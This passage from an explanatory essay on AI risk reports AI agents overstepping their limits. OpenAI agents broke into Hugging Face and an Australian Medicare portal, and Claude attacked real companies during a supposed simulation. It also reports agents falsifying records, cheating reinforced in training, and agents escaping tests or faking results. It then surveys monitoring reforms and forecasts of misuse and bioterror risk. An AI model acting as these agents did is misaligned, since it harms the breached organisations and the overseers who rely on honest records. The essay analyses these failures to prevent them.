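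Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer concerned about its data. OpenAI's own alarms went off on 19 July. It discovered that its own agents were the attackers when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

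OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That probably overstates how well the software works, because OpenAI had since improved it using what it learned from the incident.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website after OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending, not to take a hacking test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. On 19 June it entered a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and took both public and non-public data. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's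 public models. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching through old runs. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

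Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. He said the company had learned to give partial information sooner, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have found the break-in without OpenAI's email.

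The agent's conduct here is harder to excuse than Claude's, because nobody had asked it to break into anything or told it that the website was a simulation. According to bzh.life, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the site had repeatedly refused the agent's requests. OpenAI erred by running the agent without the usual safeguards, failing for weeks to notice what it had done, and then waiting another month to tell the people affected.

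### Bad engineering or misaligned AI?

Security specialists tend to stress the human errors. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses the warnings that the company missed. If this view is right, the remedy is fairly conventional. Companies should isolate their tests properly, monitor them, and give someone the job of stopping them. They could then keep building more capable models.

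If the main problem is misalignment, better isolation only helps temporarily, because more capable agents will find gaps that their developers missed. Fixing it would mean changing how companies train their models, and perhaps delaying stronger ones until the training works. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

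OpenAI's conclusion seems right, because the break-in needed both failures. Proper isolation would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face. But some agents with the same access refused to join the attack, so access alone can't explain it. The Medicare break-in is stronger evidence of misalignment, since the task was so ordinary.

The two explanations also overlap. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that the training had reinforced them. People had therefore rewarded the model for the conduct that later alarmed them, as with the imaginary ministry's AI that learned to invent debts. Such cases support both those who worry mainly about mistakes by the people directing AI and those who worry mainly about AI pursuing its own goals.

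Some of OpenAI's findings suggest that simple measures can help a lot. In its later experiments, the agents' tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. But a hundredfold reduction in 700 attackers would still leave seven, and agents that share what they find may need only one of them to succeed.

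### What the companies changed

After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI now requires monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning in all training and tests where those models can use tools. Staff had let the test continue on 27 June, but OpenAI now expects them to pause an activity if they receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false. It is also training its models to stop, or ask for help, when a task is broken.

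Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. It also temporarily halted some training and reorganised to prevent further incidents, according to the OECD's AI-written entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Anthropic's review is a good example of one company learning from another's accident, as airlines do. Anthropic might never have carried it out if OpenAI had not disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

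On 26 August, OpenAI published a long account of its failure to act on early warnings and promised clearer rules for responding. It had already known about the Medicare break-in for at least two weeks, but it still waited another two weeks before telling Australia.

Outside investigators could make such delays less likely, but they depend on the companies for access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. They relied heavily on AI to read the records and admit that it was often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They also acknowledge that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their conclusions.

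Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the period around the attack. They were not asked to examine how OpenAI responded to the warnings. The public account of the human errors therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, which made them. The account is fairly unflattering to the company, which makes it more believable, but nobody independent has confirmed it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since called for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to the models and their training data. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents disobeyed their users, escaped from tests or faked results.

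Governments have moved more slowly than the companies. By the time of the Australian inquiry's hearing in October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. The Australian government was considering a legal duty to report such incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome one. In late November the government released almost 100 pages of messages about the Medicare break-in, and it is considering an AI safety law for 2027. Until there is such a duty, how soon victims hear about a break-in depends largely on the company responsible.

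### Old mistakes and a new one

As with Challenger and Robodebt, some people at OpenAI had seen the problem before the disaster, but this did not lead anyone to stop. The agents' early intrusions had caused no obvious harm, which may have made them easier to tolerate. This resembles the habit Vaughan described at NASA. When OpenAI rebuilt its software service, it fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed the tests a day later. Sagan criticised the nuclear forces for doing much the same thing. Competition may explain some of the haste, but neither company's account shows that it did.

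In 1979, NORAD mistook a simulation for a real attack. Anthropic made almost the reverse error when Claude attacked real companies in what was supposed to be a simulation. Neither organisation had properly separated its tests from the outside world.

These mistakes came to light much sooner than some of the older ones. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in five days after Hugging Face announced it, while postmasters waited twenty years for a court to accept that Horizon was at fault. But Hugging Face had the skill and records to investigate for itself, which the postmasters lacked. The victims that noticed nothing, including Services Australia, had to rely on the company responsible to tell them. The known harm was also small, so admitting fault was less risky than it would have been after a disaster.

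Unlike the agents, none of the systems in the earlier accidents tried to falsify its own records. Fujitsu and the Post Office, not the software, hid evidence about Horizon. Air accident investigators can trust a flight recorder because it has no part in flying the aircraft. An AI agent produces some of the records of its own reasoning and actions, so investigators also need records that it can't alter.

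## Models and forecasts: how likely is serious harm?

The known harm from AI agents has been small so far, so anyone who wants to estimate the chance of a disaster has to rely on models and forecasts. The simplest model adds up many small chances. Suppose each of N users independently has a probability p of causing a disaster. The chance that nobody causes one is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one disaster is:

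1 − (1 − p)^N

For a million users and a p of one in a million, this comes to about 63%. The formula also works for years. A yearly risk of 1% becomes about 10% over ten years and 40% over fifty.

A disaster can therefore be likely even if almost everyone behaves well. But the result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. A disaster would have about a 10% chance if p were one in 10 million, and would be almost certain if p were one in 100,000.

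### Where the formula goes wrong

Real users differ enormously in how much risk they pose. Suppose ten of the million each have a one in ten chance of causing a disaster and the rest have none. The average is still one in a million, and the chance of a disaster is about 65%, almost the same as before. But a company could remove the whole risk by finding those ten people. Adding another million users, all harmless, would not change the risk, but the formula would give 86%.

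The risks from different users also aren't independent, because all users face the same safeguards. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a company's filters stop every attempt, and a 10% chance that somebody publishes a way around them. In the second case, each user has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. The average chance per user is one in a million again, but the chance of at least one disaster is only about 10%. If the filters fail, the company should expect about ten disasters.

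A war could also raise many attackers' chances of success at once. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from terrorism into how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how severe the results are. It concludes that more non-great-power conflict would probably raise the success rate and might raise the number of attempts and the severity of the results. Errors can also do widespread harm, since essential institutions may fail together if they depend on the same AI models (Sienicki and Sienicki, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, 2026).

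Defences can improve over time, which lowers the yearly risk. If that risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each year, the total risk over fifty years is a little under 10%, compared with about 40% if it never falls. If attackers improve faster than defenders, the yearly risk rises and the total will be higher than 40%.

### Is a shorter transition safer?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which build up for as long as the world remains in some condition, from step risks, which come with a single change. His example of a step risk is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

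Misuse during the transition period looks like a state risk, one that grows the longer the period lasts, because somebody might attempt an attack in any year when AI is powerful and poorly controlled. If the risk were 1.5% a year, it would be 14% over ten years and 26% over twenty. This is a reason to reach reliable control quickly.

But putting AI in charge of an army or a benefits system is a step, and rushing it could make mistakes more likely. Suppose the step has a 5% chance of ending in disaster if it takes twenty years. Finishing in ten would reduce the total risk only if the step's own chance of disaster stayed below about 18%.

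A shorter transition would also do little to reduce harm from people with harmful goals if Friederich is right that people can abuse obedient AI for as long as it exists.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Making a nuclear bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. The "easy nukes" thought experiment in Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) asks what would have happened if anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Millions of people would then have been able to destroy a city, including a few who wanted to.

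Bostrom compared inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. People have drawn many beneficial inventions and some mixed ones, but not yet a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesised that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and countries can't reliably cooperate on global problems. People's motives also vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

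He describes other vulnerabilities besides an easily made weapon. Powerful states might be tempted to use a devastating weapon because whoever struck first would win. Millions of people might each do slight harm that adds up to devastation, as in a much worse version of global warming. Researchers might accidentally cause a disaster because they didn't understand what they had discovered. The hypothesis therefore covers error and harmful goals as well as misuse.

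Bostrom did not claim to have proved the hypothesis. The absence of a black ball so far is only limited evidence against it, partly because of survivorship bias. But the thought experiment leaves little room for defence, and AI that made viruses easier to design might also make vaccines easier to design.

One of Bostrom's possible remedies is much stronger preventive policing. As an illustration, he imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI and human staff watched for forbidden activity. He did not recommend building this now, and he acknowledged that it could help a tyrant. That objection is serious because a system that might stop a terrorist would also give a malicious minister far more power than he has today, and would keep anyone who tried to organise against him under constant surveillance.

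### Well-meaning people who act alone

When many people can each take the same dangerous action, one well-meaning person's mistake can cause a disaster. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in a 2016 paper and called it the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories each decide independently whether to publish the weights of a powerful model. Publication would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and the others can't recall the copies.

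Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggested that people in this position should defer to the group. If the laboratories published only when at least six of the ten were in favour, and their mistakes were independent, the chance of a mistaken release would fall to about 1 in 7,000. The chance would fall much less if the laboratories all relied on the same faulty test.

Their advice also assumes that everyone in the group means well. Pasechnik acted alone when he told the British about the Soviet biological weapons programme. If he had deferred to the people who ran the programme, it would have stayed secret.

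### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The most detailed forecasts of harm from people using AI concern biology. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2025, reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They were asked how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test by early 2026. The generalists gave similar answers.

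The experts also estimated the yearly risk if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their median estimate was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies took measures against jailbreaks and the law required companies that sell made-to-order DNA to screen customers and orders. If these yearly risks lasted for a decade, the total risk would be about 12% without the safeguards and 4% with them.

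Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Participants had forecast a yearly risk of 1.5% once AI reached that level. In a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 77 people, including 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), gave a median of 0.3% for an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys involved different groups and slightly different questions, so their results are not directly comparable. But they suggest that experts were less alarmed after AI matched the virologists than they had expected to be, or that many didn't know it had done so.

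Forecasters in the later survey also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. The question covered accidental laboratory leaks as well as attacks. Some forecasters answered again after learning how little AI had helped novices in the laboratory trial, and their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said it would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

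### Building an estimate from its parts

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) considered only epidemics that individuals or very small groups start on purpose. He separately estimated how many people could make a suitable virus and evade the authorities, how many would try in a given year, and how often an attack would start an epidemic.

In Righetti's main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The number of people who could engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000. But the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%, because he expects the newly capable people to be less likely to try. He assumes that 0.3 in a million people with doctorates in laboratory biology would try each year, but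 only 0.06 in a million of the graduates.

AI may not have reached either of these thresholds. In the trial with novices, the models of mid-2025 produced no jump in laboratory success. AI may be closer to the threshold for help with planning. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Congress's auditors, GAO, reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. The article's examples are bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, which need different skills from a biological attack.

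Righetti's 90% interval for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, or from about one epidemic every 700 years to one every eight. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed his report gave somewhat lower medians, 0.1% without the AI help and 0.6% with it. They had seen his estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would be. Righetti also co-wrote the institute's 2025 study, so the two sources aren't fully independent.

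### Surveys about weapons and concentrated power

Experts give much higher probabilities when the question is broader. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists in AI risk, conducted in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, participants saw anonymous summaries of the others' answers and could revise their own. For each danger in their field, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The highest level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy.

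Experts estimated, on average, a 21% chance of catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks and an 18% chance from concentration of power if governments and companies took no new measures against AI's dangers. With practical and cost-effective measures, the estimates fell to 12% and 11%. The 95% intervals for the estimates without new measures were 15–28% and 12–25%. These intervals describe uncertainty about the average, but individual experts disagreed sharply about the worst outcomes.

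These figures differ from a yearly risk of 0.3% partly because the definitions differ. A series of expensive cyberattacks could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030. They also suspect that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk are more worried than other experts. Participants estimated probabilities only for dangers in their own fields.

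Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the combined risk from all 24 dangers, and they warned that the catastrophes are probably correlated. It would therefore be a mistake to combine the estimates with the formula for independent risks. Eighteen of the dangers received at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so if they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. If the same conditions tended to cause all of them, the chance could be as low as about 22%, the figure for the most likely one.

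In an earlier survey, from 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers who had published at leading AI conferences how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. About 73% thought substantial or extreme concern was right for AI that helps dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. About the same share said this of authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations. The answers show that these worries are common among AI researchers, but they don't measure how likely the scenarios are, because someone can be extremely concerned about a 1% chance of disaster.

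### How might the first major attack happen?

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur. These predictions are the authors' own judgements, not survey results.

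Stephen Casper, one of the paper's authors, told the Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. He expects the attack to involve biology, chemistry or hacking. He thinks the attacker will probably use an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one, because a closed model with all the best safeguards is hard to misuse consistently.

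An attack could publicly disprove Casper's prediction about the type of model, for instance if the attacker used a very well protected closed model. He is less precise about timing. He says that something will eventually happen and that there are credible risks within months or a year or two, if not now, so a year without an incident would not disprove his claim. His one dated guess is that an open-weight model may match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 by around Christmas 2026, because open models usually trail closed ones by about six months.

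Other analysts expect less dramatic change. CTC Sentinel (2026) argues that many anticipated threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". These are good reasons to doubt that terrorists will rush to make engineered viruses, but weaker reasons to doubt that they will use AI for hacking, since an open-weight model may soon be both cheap and reliable.

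### How earlier forecasts fared

Past warnings about terrorism have often been too pessimistic. In 2005 experts surveyed for the US senator Richard Lugar put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%, according to Righetti. Insurgents in Iraq did set off chlorine bombs in 2006 and 2007, but these were crude weapons. This suggests caution about experts' estimates of what terrorists can do, though a single five-year period can't refute a 50% forecast. Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* describes how fear of terrorists with weapons far worse than chlorine bombs helped lead the United States to invade Iraq in 2003, but argues that AI and synthetic biology may now make the old fears realistic.

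Forecasts have often underestimated AI's progress. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median expert expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected 2035. AI reached that standard in 2025. It also reached the virology threshold years before most forecasters expected.

But the institute's forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI and 12% of those without it to complete the three central tasks, but only about 5% and 7% did. Superforecasters came closest, predicting 16% and 8%. The virologists were furthest off, predicting 40% and 30%.

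AI has passed difficult tests sooner than forecasters expected but has helped people less with practical work than they predicted. The first error tends to make estimates of the danger too low and the second too high, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

### Harms that few people forecast

Forecasters prefer questions with answers that people can check later, which may be why few forecasts cover human error or a seizure of power. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is easy to detect, even if its cause is disputed. It is much harder to say when a leader finished taking control of a country, or to count the households that an AI wrongly refused.

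Saeri and colleagues come closest, but their category for concentrated power includes the unequal distribution of AI's benefits, so the 18% is not the chance of a coup. Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is more specific, but it was a guess he made in an interview. In Saeri and colleagues' study, the category nearest to human error is "overreliance and unsafe use". It ranked 20th of the 24 dangers by severity, but eighth when all the participants chose the three that worried them most.

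Forecasts may omit some harms because nobody has thought of them. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can't assign probabilities to disasters they haven't imagined, and that people tend to infer future dangers only from past ones. They propose that analysts invent and refine catastrophic scenarios before estimating how likely they are.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends relying less on prediction, since experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude. It recommends that governments instead develop abilities useful in many possible crises. For example, a finance ministry that could switch off its AI and pay benefits by hand for a month would be better prepared for both a faulty rule and a stolen password, whichever was more likely.
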